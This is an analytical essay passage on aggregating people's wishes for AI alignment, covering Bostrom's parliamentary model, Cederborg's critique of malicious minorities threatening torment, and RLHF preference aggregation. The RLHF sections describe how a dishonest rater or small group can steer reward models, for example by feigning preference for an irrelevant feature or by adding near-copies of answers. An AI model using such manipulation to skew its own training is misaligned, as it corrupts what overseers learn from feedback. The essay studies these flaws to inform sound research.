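Yudkowsky's 2004 paper does not say exactly how much one person's strong wish should count against another's. The Arbital page suggests settling conflicts between people's wishes with a parliamentary model, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Such a person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide.

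Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, worked the idea out in detail. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pie. She divides the rest among theories that object to eating pigs, clams or both. The human-welfare theory has more delegates than any other, but Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which is few delegates' first choice but which none of them strongly objects to.

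The delegates in this scheme bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. The lottery is their negotiation baseline, meaning the outcome if they fail to agree. It gives large groups a reason to negotiate with small ones, since even an option with few votes has some chance of winning the lottery. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates do not know that.

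For a superintelligent AI, the model would give a delegate to each person instead of each theory. Arbital's page presents this as a way to protect minorities. If a few people strongly objected to hurting animals, and everyone else gained little from it, the few could use most of their influence to stop it.

In the running example, the baseline is the same as random dictatorship, so each delegate has a one-in-a-million chance of getting her person's favourite outcome. But the delegates can agree on a compromise instead, such as the smaller humanity that all million people preferred to the random draw.

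They would not agree on E, as long as E is the worst outcome on offer for the majority. Score C at 1 and E at 0 for a majority member. If the talks fail, she expects

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

She will therefore reject any compromise that leaves her below 0.999, so the minority can extract at most 0.1% of the distance between C and E from her. This limit does not depend on *r*, because someone who longs for E cannot threaten the majority with anything worse than someone who mildly prefers it can. Since the option with the most votes actually wins, E would lose even if the talks failed, unless the majority split its votes among at least 1,000 different futures.

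A thousandth of a very large loss can still be substantial, though. Suppose majority members care so much about future generations that E would be 2,000 times as bad for them as losing half their wealth. They would then give up half their wealth to avoid a 0.1% chance of E. Members who find any chance of E unacceptable would give up anything short of E itself to avoid even a tiny chance of it.

### Threatening something worse than extinction

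The minority becomes far more powerful if it wants something that others consider worse than extinction. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg describes Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. The other delegates think Bill's vote might decide the outcome, so they have to offer him something in exchange for not voting to make everyone else suffer. The more harm he wants to inflict, the larger the concession he can demand, and the more power he gets over the AI.

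Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to the Arbital page in 2023. He considers a group of 1% of the population who would like to create a hell for everyone else. They really want this and are not bluffing. Suppose hell is 100 times as bad for the others as heaven is good, compared with nothing. The lottery is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of the others. They would rather have nothing at all than face the lottery, so the 1% can demand everything. Yudkowsky concluded that no one should start from a random dictator as the negotiation baseline. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to put his proposal into practice.

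The problem is easy to miss in the parliament's original setting. Moral theories disagree about what people should do, but hardly anyone believes a theory that makes hurting the other theories a goal. Cederborg points out that among billions of people, some will certainly want to hurt others.

Newberry and Ord argue that their parliament resists fanaticism because a theory cannot gain influence just by treating more decisions as high-stakes. That is true of the theory's own stakes, but a delegate can still gain influence by threatening what the other delegates care about, because the lottery gives every such threat some chance of being carried out.

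In the standing example, let T again be a future of permanent torment, which for a majority member is *h* times as far below E as C is above it. Suppose the 1,000 minority members now like T best and E second. If the talks fail, a majority member's expected utility is 0.999 − 0.001 × *h*. Once *h* exceeds 999, she would prefer the certainty of E to the lottery that follows failed talks. The minority could therefore offer E as a compromise, and all million people would prefer it to the lottery.

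Whether the delegates actually settle on E is a separate question, because other agreements might suit everyone better. For example, they could bargain over the resources the AI controls. Let the majority's score fall in proportion to the resources it gives up, from 1 if it keeps everything to 0 if it loses everything. The most that the minority can then demand is

share of resources = (1 + *h*) ÷ 1,000

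It may have to settle for less. The mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining rule that picks the agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the baseline. The last column of the table applies his rule, assuming that minority members value resources in proportion to their share and would like owning everything as much as T. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Cederborg or Yudkowsky.

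| *h* | Most the minority can demand | Minority's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (T is no worse than E) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 99 | 10% | 0.11% |
| 999 | everything | 0.2% |
| 99,999 | everything | about 10% |
| 999,999 | everything | everything |

Nash's rule counts the gains of all 999,000 majority members separately, so it gives the minority much less than the most it could demand. Yudkowsky's figures show when a small group can demand everything, but what it gets depends on how the delegates divide the gains from agreeing. The concession still grows without limit as the threat gets worse, so a fairer way of dividing the gains only means that a large concession takes a worse threat.

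As under range normalisation, including torment (T) among the possible outcomes favours malicious people over compassionate ones. Someone who wants humanity to end (E) in order to prevent suffering also dreads T, so she can threaten nothing worse than E. If a malicious group threatens T, she has to make concessions along with the majority.

It may be hard to exclude torment from the delegates' options. They are choosing what a superintelligent AI will do, and such an AI could probably devise something worse than anything people had thought to rule out. Even a group that only wants humanity to end might want the end to be slow and painful, which the majority would find much worse than the E they had pictured.

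### What the repairs cost

One proposed fix keeps the lottery as the baseline but lets delegates vote only for changes that make nobody worse off. The fanatics could no longer vote for torment, so they would lose their bargaining power. Cederborg argues that this leaves delegates nothing to vote for, because in a large population anything a powerful AI could do, including doing nothing, makes someone worse off. For example, ending humanity is worse for the majority, and improving humanity's chances of survival is worse for people who want it to end.

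A defender could reply that the AI should do nothing when no permitted change exists. That would be safe if humanity could survive without the AI's help. But if an asteroid were approaching, any one person who wants humanity to end could veto deflecting it, even though the rule was designed to protect people from that tiny minority.

Another repair drops the lottery and lets the largest bloc win. A minority of one in a thousand then has no bargaining power, but any united majority can do whatever it likes. Cederborg imagines that 51% of people think it would be sort of nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Under this rule they would get their way, even though their preference is weak. In ordinary politics, a narrow majority with such a weak preference would hold back for fear of civil war, but a superintelligent AI could carry out the policy without any risk to them. With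 the lottery, they would back down at once, because the 49% would have real bargaining power.

Without the lottery, humanity would likewise end if 51% of people slightly preferred it, even if the other 49% desperately wanted to live. Surveys suggest this is unlikely today, since fewer than one person in ten calls extinction good. It would be more likely if extrapolation changed many people's minds.

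The Arbital page describes a way to catch bad results before the AI acts. The AI would work out what everyone's extrapolated volition recommends, and then check whether the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors would accept it. If they would not, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everybody else's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors would vote on the new result too, and if they rejected it, the AI would shut down.

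This filter would probably remove someone whose wish for humanity to end came from spite, but it would not remove an antinatalist who cared about other people and would take account of their wishes if she were in charge. However, only the contributors would hold a veto, and the final shutdown is safe only if humanity can survive without the AI. Cederborg would instead give each person influence over any wish that refers to them.

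The outcome also depends on who gets a delegate. The Arbital page limits the parliament to people now alive, so future generations would have no delegates and would depend on living people to care about them. It also leaves out other mammals, partly because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange. Someone who wants humanity to end for the sake of other species would presumably want them included. If every mouse had a delegate, the people who want humanity to continue could easily be in the minority.

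### How rare the fanatics would have to be

Defenders of the parliamentary model reply that true fanatics are rare, so their votes count for little. Many people who say that others deserve eternal punishment might also think differently if they knew more. The surveys of attitudes to extinction do not show how many would still hold that view, since none included a question about whether respondents wanted everyone else to suffer.

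Rarity does help. If a share *p* of the population wants torment, it can demand everything only if

*h* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

This ratio equals the break-even *r* under the utilitarian sum, so for one person in a million, torment would have to be about a million times as far below extinction as a good future is above it.

An *h* of a million is far beyond ordinary experience, but a superintelligent AI might be able to keep people alive and suffering for a very long time. If a year of torment corresponds to an *h* of 1, and every further year is equally bad, a million years would be enough for a group of one in a million to demand everything. A limit on how bad any outcome can count as would prevent this. Suppose nothing counts as more than 10,000 times as far below extinction as a good future is above it. The same group could then demand only about 1% of the AI's resources, which is still 10,000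 times its share of the population.

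## Training AI models on the judgments of many people

Developers can't yet read people's wishes from their minds, so they ask. They mostly use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) attributes to all the leading AI companies. It has three steps:

1. People known as raters see a request and two possible answers, and pick the answer they prefer.
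2. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every answer a score, including answers no rater has seen.
3. Developers train the AI to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it answered before.

When raters disagree, the second step combines their choices into a single score. This makes it a collective choice rule, although engineers designed it as a statistical estimate. To compare it with the other rules, we can suppose that raters judged answers about what should become of humanity, including E and C.

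### Never wavering looks like caring a lot

The usual way to infer scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If *u*(A) and *u*(B) are a rater's scores for two answers, then

chance that she picks A = e^*u*(A) ÷ (e^*u*(A) + e^*u*(B))

Solving for the scores shows how large a gap the model infers from a rater who picks A with frequency *p*:

*u*(A) − *u*(B) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

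| How often she picks A | Inferred gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |
| Always | no limit |

In this model, consistent choices therefore count as strong preferences. Someone with a slight but settled liking for short answers picks the short one every time, which produces a very large gap between the two answers' scores. Someone who cares deeply about a hard question may keep changing her mind and end up with a gap near zero. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a separate number for how closely a rater's choices follow the scores. But choices reveal only the product of that number and the gap, so a consistent rater who cares little can look the same as an erratic rater who cares a lot.

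A rater who always makes the same choice between two options would get an infinite gap between their scores, so methods need to limit the gap. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a penalty that grows with the square of each score. If a rater always picks E over C, her gap is about 3.9 when the penalty's weight is 0.01 and about 5.8 when it is 0.001, so how intense her preference looks depends on a setting the developers chose.

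Suppose a community worked out each person's gap and added the gaps up. If majority members picked C 73% of the time, each minority member would need a gap of more than 999 for E to win. To demonstrate a gap that large, she could pick C no more than about once in 10⁴³⁴ choices. No real record of choices could be long enough to establish this, so only a very loose bound would let E win. In practice, majority members would presumably pick C every time too, so everyone would reach the same bound and E would lose by 999 to 1.

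Developers can also favour consistent raters by removing inconsistent ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings aren't real preferences, because people often answer without having an opinion or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing noise is sensible, but single-minded people easily pass a test of consistency. If the filter removed half the majority and none of the minority, the minority's share would double from 0.1% to 0.2%.

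### Pooling and the Borda count

Developers usually pool all raters' comparisons and fit a single set of scores to them. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it would win, on average, against the other answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

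The best-fitting scores predict exactly the average win rate each answer had among raters. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer that won more often must have the higher score.

Borda counts use rank instead of strength of feeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's count is the share of answers a rater likes less than that one, averaged over all raters. A minority member therefore adds the same amount to E's count whether her *r* is 2 or 2,000. Because the majority ranks E last, E's count is 0.001, while the average over all answers is ½, so E loses at any *r*.

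The same insensitivity can hurt people with ordinary needs. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which helps most students slightly and harms poor students a great deal. But they also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

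A small group could combine two well-known weaknesses of Borda counts. Voters can gain by ranking a strong rival last, and adding near-copies of an option can change the winner. Suppose the answers are E, C and 999 versions of the torment T, and one voter in 1,000 is in the minority. Each voter gives an answer one point for every answer ranked below it. A majority member ranks C first and E second, so C gets 1,000 points and E gets 999, a difference of only one point. A minority member who ranks E first and falsely ranks C last gives E 1,000 points and C none. Among 1,000 voters, the minority member's 1,000-point difference outweighs the majority's combined 999, and E wins. If the minority member honestly ranked C second, E would lose by 999 to 1.

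Near-copies are common because language models phrase the same idea in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it. The 999 torments would then count as roughly one. But someone has to decide how to measure closeness, much as someone had to choose weights for the options when normalising utilities by their variance.

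The Borda result also assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that each answer's score can vary independently of the others. Real reward models have to generalise, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. In principle, E could outscore C even if every rater preferred C.

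### What comparisons hide

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average utility a community can lose because training relies on comparisons. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in utility between two answers multiplied by a steadiness β. At β = 10, a rater with the largest possible gap picks the answer she likes less about once in 22,000 comparisons.

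In one of their cases, a small minority gives one answer a utility of 1 and all others 0, while everyone else slightly prefers the other answers. The groups are sized so that every comparison comes out even, so the data do not show which answer the minority prefers. With a minority of one in a thousand and β = 10, this happens when the minority's preference is about 5,000 times as strong as everyone else's (*r* ≈ 5,000). The minority then has five times as much at stake in total as the majority, but no method that uses only one comparison from each rater can detect its preference.

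This requires a majority that hardly cares, with each member picking her preferred answer only 50.05% of the time. If they picked C over E even 51% of the time, the minority could not outweigh them, even if each of its members picked E every time. Intense preferences can therefore change the result of pooled comparisons on minor matters, but can hardly do so on a question like extinction.

Gölz and colleagues also construct a case in which training favours a tiny group and leaves everyone else worse off. The figures below come from applying that case to the running example at β = 10, where D is again the miserable future in which humanity continues.

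| Answer | Utility for the majority | Utility for the minority | Share of comparisons won against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06% |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0.10% |

Nearly everyone picks C over both D and E. But minority members always pick E over C and choose between D and C at random, so E beats C more often than D does. If C appears in the comparisons more than about 1,100 times as often as each of the others, E scores higher than D. Raters would prefer D to E 73% of the time, but they hardly ever see that pair.

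This does no harm if the AI can answer C. But suppose it almost never gave that answer before training, and the penalty for drifting keeps it from starting. It must then choose between D and E, and training pushes it towards E, although D's average utility is about 100 times E's. This case depends on raters seeing a very different mix of answers from the one the AI produces. Gölz and colleagues do not settle how large the loss can be when the two mixes match.

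They recommend another method, Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. It trains the AI towards a mix of answers that no other available mix would beat in direct comparisons, so it would choose D here. The best possible average utility is at most about β ÷ 2 times what this method achieves, and no method can guarantee a better result when each rater makes only one comparison.

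### One rater who pretends to love rhyme

Everything above except the trick with near-copies assumes that raters answer honestly. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study what happens when they don't. Each of *k* raters judges a fixed set of *n* pairs of answers, and the method knows who made each choice. A rater's score for an answer is the sum of its measurable features, each multiplied by her personal weight for that feature. The overall size of a rater's weights can be at most *B*. The method estimates every rater's weights and picks the answer with the highest total score across raters. A dishonest rater labels her pairs as someone with different weights would.

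The main example uses illustrative numbers and features. Ten raters care only about how well an answer defends human survival, and an eleventh cares only about how far it promotes extinction. Each rater gives a weight of 1 to the feature they care about and 0 to the rest. The bound is 10.

| Feature | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defends survival | 0.99 | 0 |
| Promotes extinction | 0 | 0.1 |
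| Rhymes | 0 | 0.995 |

If everyone is honest, answer 1 wins by 9.9 to 0.1. The eleventh rater would gain little by exaggerating her love of extinction, because answer 2 contains so little of it that even a weight of 10 gives the answer a total of only 1. But if she pretends to care only about rhyme, with a weight of 10, answer 2 scores 9.95 and wins. Nobody cares about rhyme, so the other raters' weights don't offset hers. The winning answer's true total falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

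Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. They report the loss as a total but define welfare as an average, so the loss per rater is smaller by a factor of *k*. The manipulation also requires a bound loose enough for one rater to claim as much as all the others really feel. If every majority member in the standing example has a weight of 1 and the bound is 10, the whole minority can claim only about 10,000 units against the majority's 999,000.

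### The price of honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives people no incentive to lie, can do *k* times worse than the best policy. Any such method would yield a strategyproof voting rule, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries apply.

In the proof's hardest case, each of the *k* raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else. They all share a second choice, worth nearly 1 to each of them. Picking this compromise would give a total of nearly *k*. But a strategyproof method has to rely on drawing a rater at random or on choosing between two fixed answers, so when there are many answers it can't reliably find the compromise. It usually ends up with a total of about 1, which with a million raters is about a million times less than the compromise would give.

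Few real disagreements are like this. In the running example, 999,000 people share a favourite, and at *r* = 1 picking a rater at random loses only about 0.1% of what is at stake.

The theorem also doesn't cover training in which each request has only two possible answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a separate vote on each request is then strategyproof, because it uses only which answer each person prefers, not how strongly. E would lose every vote against C, and any intense minority with a better cause would lose too.

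### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is nearly strategyproof in a narrower setting. It estimates each rater's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and trains the AI on the medians. Since the estimates are uncertain, it picks the policy that does best in the worst case across all the weights that fit each rater's choices reasonably well.

The most important assumption is that the AI can vary each feature of its answers, on average, without changing the others. The rhyming answer violates this assumption because the AI can't promote extinction without rhyming. If the assumption holds, the best policy depends only on whether each median is positive or negative, so the method amounts to a majority vote on every feature. A rater who likes a feature with a negative median can't make the median positive by claiming to like it more.

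A rater may still gain a little by lying when the weights are estimated rather than exact. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, as long as each rater's comparisons cover everything the AI might do, not only what it should do.

In the standing example, let the feature be support for E. Majority members have a weight of −1 and minority members a weight of *r*.

average weight = (1,000 × *r* − 999,000) ÷ 1,000,000

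median weight = −1

The average turns positive once the minority's score, *r*, exceeds 999, but the median stays at −1 even if *r* is a billion. A minority of one in a thousand can change the median's sign only when everyone else is almost evenly split between positive and negative scores.

Using the median overrides sincere minorities just as much. Suppose 80% of students would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, with a weight of −1, and the other 20% badly need the information, with a weight of +10. The average is +1.2 but the median is −1, so a chatbot that follows the median stops mentioning the grant.

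This also limits another of the paper's results, that the policy approaches the best one for average welfare as raters and comparisons increase. That result requires the median weight to approach the average, which happens if people's weights are spread evenly around the average, but not if a few people feel far more strongly than the rest. At *r* = 2,000, the average weight on E is about +1 and the median is −1, however many people take part. People who want humanity to continue would welcome this failure, because a policy based on the average would favor E.

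Training could also require too many comparisons. One term in the paper's upper bound on lost welfare grows with the number of raters divided by the square root of the number of pairs each rater judges. With a million raters, that term is small only if each judges well over a trillion pairs. The real requirement may be much lower, because the actual loss can be smaller than the bound.

Adding up features is an awkward way to describe extinction. Ending births in every country would end humanity, which is worse than the sum of the local tragedies, and separate weights for each country can't express that. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that designers can handle such cases by adding features, such as one for births ending everywhere. But the AI can't vary that feature independently of the others, so the median method would lose its guarantee.

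### Paying and checking raters

Payments are another way to encourage honesty. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers groups that each submit a reward model for training a single AI. Without payments, a group can usually gain by understating how much it likes some answers, which makes the AI more likely to give the group's favourites. The paper proposes payments similar to the Clarke tax. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

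*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions older schemes that pay people for subjective judgments nobody can check, some of which reward raters for agreeing with each other. This would discourage careless clicking, but a rater whose opinion is held by only one person in a thousand would earn more by hiding it.

Money is harder to use when the raters are ordinary users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that developers can't give anonymous users contracts or tests. It suggests showing them one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model, and trusting users who tend to prefer the stronger model's answers. That would catch careless users, but someone who wants humanity to end could judge recipes and code well and lie only about extinction.

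Developers could also collect better evidence of intensity. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per rater can reveal much more than one, and that the time raters take to choose gives some indication of how strongly they feel. But raters who know this can change how long they take to misrepresent the strength of their preferences.

### When raters disagree

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI systems settle disagreements between raters by majority vote. Developers have several raters judge the same pair of answers, keep the answer most of them chose, and discard the split as noise. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. The Copeland rule ignores both how strongly people feel and how large each majority was. In the standing example, a single randomly drawn rater has a one in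 a thousand chance of preferring E, while a panel of three has only about a three in a million chance of backing E by majority.

Some developers rely partly on written principles. In Constitutional AI, an AI model judges answers against a list of them, called a constitution. This could keep a few raters from shifting the AI's view of extinction, but Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to combine people's preferences to write the constitution and use discretion when its principles conflict.

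Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest recording the disagreement. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each answer, so the AI can avoid answers that do badly near the bottom of the range. They tested this on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick it. The figure was 13% for one version of their model, which scored answers by the bottom 1% of the range. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

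Applied to people, that rule would reject E, which nearly everyone hates, and accept C, because a minority of 0.1% is too small to affect the bottom 1%. But if 2% of people hated C, it could score as badly as E. A rule this cautious gives a veto to any group larger than its cut-off.

Other researchers propose training separate reward models for different groups, or adapting the AI to each user. An antinatalist could then have a chatbot that shares her outlook while her neighbour has one that doesn't, but whether humanity goes extinct can't vary from person to person.

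### Answers are not decisions

Feedback training shapes what a model tends to say. Developers don't poll the world's population about what should happen and then carry out the result. They choose the raters and the questions, and they can overrule the answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters might have: extending the designers' own judgment, providing evidence about some fact, or exercising authority on behalf of the public. Only in the third role would their preferences have a claim to settle anything, and then only how a model should answer.

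The consequences of a mistake also depend on whether a system only gives answers or carries them out. In the standing example, a model that picked its answers with the probabilities inferred from pooled comparisons would recommend E in one conversation out of a thousand. In a chatbot, this would be an alarming fault, but developers could correct it by retraining. Using a procedure that carried out its answer would be the same gamble as drawing one ballot at random.

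A developer using a reward model for such a decision would also have very little relevant evidence. Halpern and colleagues stress that raters see only a sparse sample of possible questions and answers, and that the model extrapolates to the rest. Its score for extinction could come largely from comparisons about other subjects, so a pretended love of rhyme could count in favour of E. Training an AI hard towards high scores makes this worse, because it can turn a small error in the scores into a large change in what the AI does.

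## Leaving out wishes about other people's lives

Every rule discussed so far, from utilitarian sums to the training of AI models, counts a wish regardless of why someone has it. A community could instead decide which wishes deserve to count and weigh only those.

Goodin (1986), in *Laundering preferences*, explains why a community might want to leave out some wishes. A starving person may get as much satisfaction from indulging his sadism as from being fed, and anyone who looks only at the amount of satisfaction can't tell the two apart. Goodin's remedy is an "input filter", which discards certain kinds of wish before the community adds up the rest. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, reports a similar comparison by Sen. In one society, the government taxes a rich person to help a poor one. In another, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If the gains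 and losses are the same in both societies, a utilitarian has to rate the two equally.

The utilitarian R. M. Hare thought such cases too fanciful to test a moral theory. He argued that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang answers that the hatred doesn't have to be extraordinary if there are enough haters and few enough victims. Hare's defence works better for a sudden ending than for a gradual one. In the standing example, a sudden ending would kill 999 people against their will for each person who wants E, while a gradual ending would harm each opponent much less.

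### A filter for malice

Harsanyi, whom Chang quotes at length, would leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued from within utilitarianism that people's moral obligations to each other come from general goodwill and human sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi excluded only the hostile part of someone's personality, so a malicious person's wishes for food, friends and a long life still count like everyone else's.

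How much this protects the majority depends on the minority's motives. Suppose half of the 1,000 hate humanity and the other half want to end suffering. The filter leaves 500 people in favour of E, so the break-even *r* doubles from 999 to 1,998. If nobody in the minority is malicious, it stays at 999. Chang adds that giving objectionable wishes less weight would not be enough, because a large enough group could still prevail. If the community counted the minority's wishes at a tenth of their strength, E would win once *r* exceeded 9,990.

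The filter helps more when people bargain, because it removes the threat of torment (T), which a malicious minority could otherwise use to demand everything from a parliament of delegates.

Many people have mixed motives, though. Someone who pities suffering animals may also despise the people who make them suffer. If her stake in E is 1,500, and 900 of that comes from contempt, Harsanyi's rule should count only the other 600. No lottery question could separate the two amounts, and she may not know them herself.

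### A filter for every wish about others

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a much wider filter. He called a preference personal if it concerns a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external if it concerns what other people get. Suppose a state law school excludes black applicants. A white applicant may favour this because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences, leaving out kind external preferences as well as cruel ones, along with moral disapproval of how others live.

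Dworkin's reason was equality. He thought utilitarianism appeals to people because it treats everyone's wishes equally. If external preferences count, someone's chance of getting what she wants depends partly on how much others respect or like her. If they don't, she loses out both to people who compete with her for the same goods and to people who have nothing of their own at stake. He called this a form of double counting.

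Harsanyi later accepted the wider filter in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, which discusses wishes about the distant future or remote parts of the universe. Several philosophers had suggested that such wishes shouldn't affect how well a person's life goes, although wishes about her family and close friends should. Harsanyi doubted that this needed a special rule, because a sensible person would give remote matters very low priority. But he was certain that a community should leave out these wishes, and all other external preferences, when it adds up utilities. The exclusion makes a difference for members of the minority because they give such a wish the highest priority.

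Ng would instead ignore a person's concern for others where it doesn't affect her own happiness, but count any happiness she feels because others are doing well. By the same logic, a minority member's relief at the end of births would count, but only while she lived to feel it.

### What is left on each side

The table shows which wishes survive Harsanyi's original filter for malice and which survive a filter that keeps only personal preferences.

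| Wish | Malice filter | Personal preferences only |
|---|---|---|
| To end humanity out of hatred | Out | Out |
| To end humanity to prevent suffering | Counts | Out |
| To die oneself | Counts | Counts |
| To stay alive | Counts | Counts |
| To have children | Counts | Counts |
| That humanity go on after one's own death | Counts | Out |

If the ending is sudden, the wider filter protects the majority almost completely. The majority's stake in staying alive still counts, while the minority's wish to end humanity doesn't, whatever the value of *r*. The only difficult case is someone who finds her own life unbearable and wants to die, because that wish is personal and so still counts. But the community could satisfy it without killing anyone else, so E would lose to a future in which she alone dies.

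If births stop instead, the filter also removes most of what the majority has at stake, including the wish that there be people in 300 years and any concern for the happiness of future generations. It leaves mainly the wish to have children and an interest in having younger people around in old age.

This rule also ignores the minority's wish for extinction, so the result depends on ordinary interests unrelated to extinction. Suppose 200,000 of the million people still want children, and each would lose 1 unit if births stopped. The other 800,000 would pay lower taxes, because there would be no schools to fund, and would find houses cheaper. If those benefits were worth 0.3 units to each of them, after allowing for a lonelier old age, E would win by 240,000 units to 200,000, even if all million people would be sorry to see humanity end.

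The cost of old age without younger people might well exceed those savings, in which case E would lose. But it seems wrong for the decision to depend on this comparison while the community ignores what nearly everyone thinks about the survival of humanity.

The result also depends heavily on how the filter treats personal wishes that rest on moral ones. Dworkin wanted to leave out a person's wish to have less so that others could have more, because he considered it parasitic on an external preference. Chang objects that a planner who followed this rule wouldn't count the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and so would see their recycling as wasted effort and have a reason to discourage it. Chang would count any wish about how to live one's own life, whatever the reason for it. An antinatalist's decision to have no children would then count in full, and only her wish that others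 have none would be left out. If someone wants a child partly because she wants humanity to continue, her wish for a child would also count in full.

### Rights, and what everyone would rather avoid

A vote mixes people's personal and external reasons, and nobody can separate them afterwards, so Dworkin proposed rights that override the majority in matters where external preferences would probably decide the outcome, such as speech and sexual relationships. Whether other people may go on living seems an obvious matter to add to that list.

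Rights would settle the running example without adding up anyone's preferences. If everyone has a right not to be killed, any one of the 999,000 can stop a sudden ending by invoking it. If everyone may decide whether to have children, the minority can have none and try to persuade others, but births stop only if everyone else also chooses to have none.

Sen showed in 1970 that such rights can lead to an outcome that everyone would prefer to avoid, a result economists call the liberal paradox. His example was about the right to read a book that others disapprove of. The example below has the same logic, but is about a child whom either Ann or Ben could have and raise.

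| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | No child | Ann raises it | Ben raises it |
| Ben | Ann raises it | Ben raises it | No child |

Ann is an antinatalist, but if there must be a child, she would rather raise it herself than let Ben teach it to want a large family. Ben wants there to be a child, and would rather Ann raise it because he hopes motherhood would change her mind. Ann uses her right to remain childless, and Ben uses his right to become a father. So Ben raises the child, although both would have preferred Ann to do it.

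The same thing can happen to a whole community. Suppose all million people want humanity to continue, but each would rather leave the work of raising children to others. If everyone exercises the right to remain childless, humanity gradually ends, against everyone's wishes. Sen concluded that a community can't always follow unanimous preferences if it also respects rights. But he conceded that the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members want has something very central in it.

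Counting only people's preferences about their own lives resolves the dispute between Ann and Ben, because their rankings conflict only over what the other should do. It makes the result worse for the community of a million, because it discards the unanimous wish that humanity continue but keeps everyone's reluctance to raise children. The gradual ending then counts as a success.

Chang proposes that people be free to trade away their rights. Ann could agree to raise the child if Ben promised not to have one, and a community that wanted humanity to continue could pay those who mind parenthood least. Humanity could survive even if some people refused to contribute. But a sudden ending would require all 999,000 opponents to give up their right to live, so a single refusal would prevent it.

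### Influence over wishes about oneself

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg doubts that rights like those that limit governments can protect anyone from a superintelligent AI, because it would be very good at finding ways around them. The most important thing for Steve, his example of an ordinary person, is what the AI wants for Steve. Cederborg therefore demands that each person have meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts.

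Cederborg illustrates the demand with Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to remain the kind of person who enjoys it. Billions of other people want him to change, everyone feels equally strongly, and nobody holds any view about personal autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants would alter Dave's mind, but giving Dave influence over preferences about himself would require leaving him alone. Cederborg therefore concludes that his demand is incompatible with any AI whose goal is to do what a group wants, however it combines the group's wishes.

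In the standing example, Cederborg's demand largely rules out a sudden ending. The AI could want E only by wanting each of 999,000 people dead, and each of them would have influence over the AI's preference about them. Unlike Dworkin's filter, the demand doesn't require anyone to examine motives, so it would stop a compassionate member of the minority as firmly as a malicious one.

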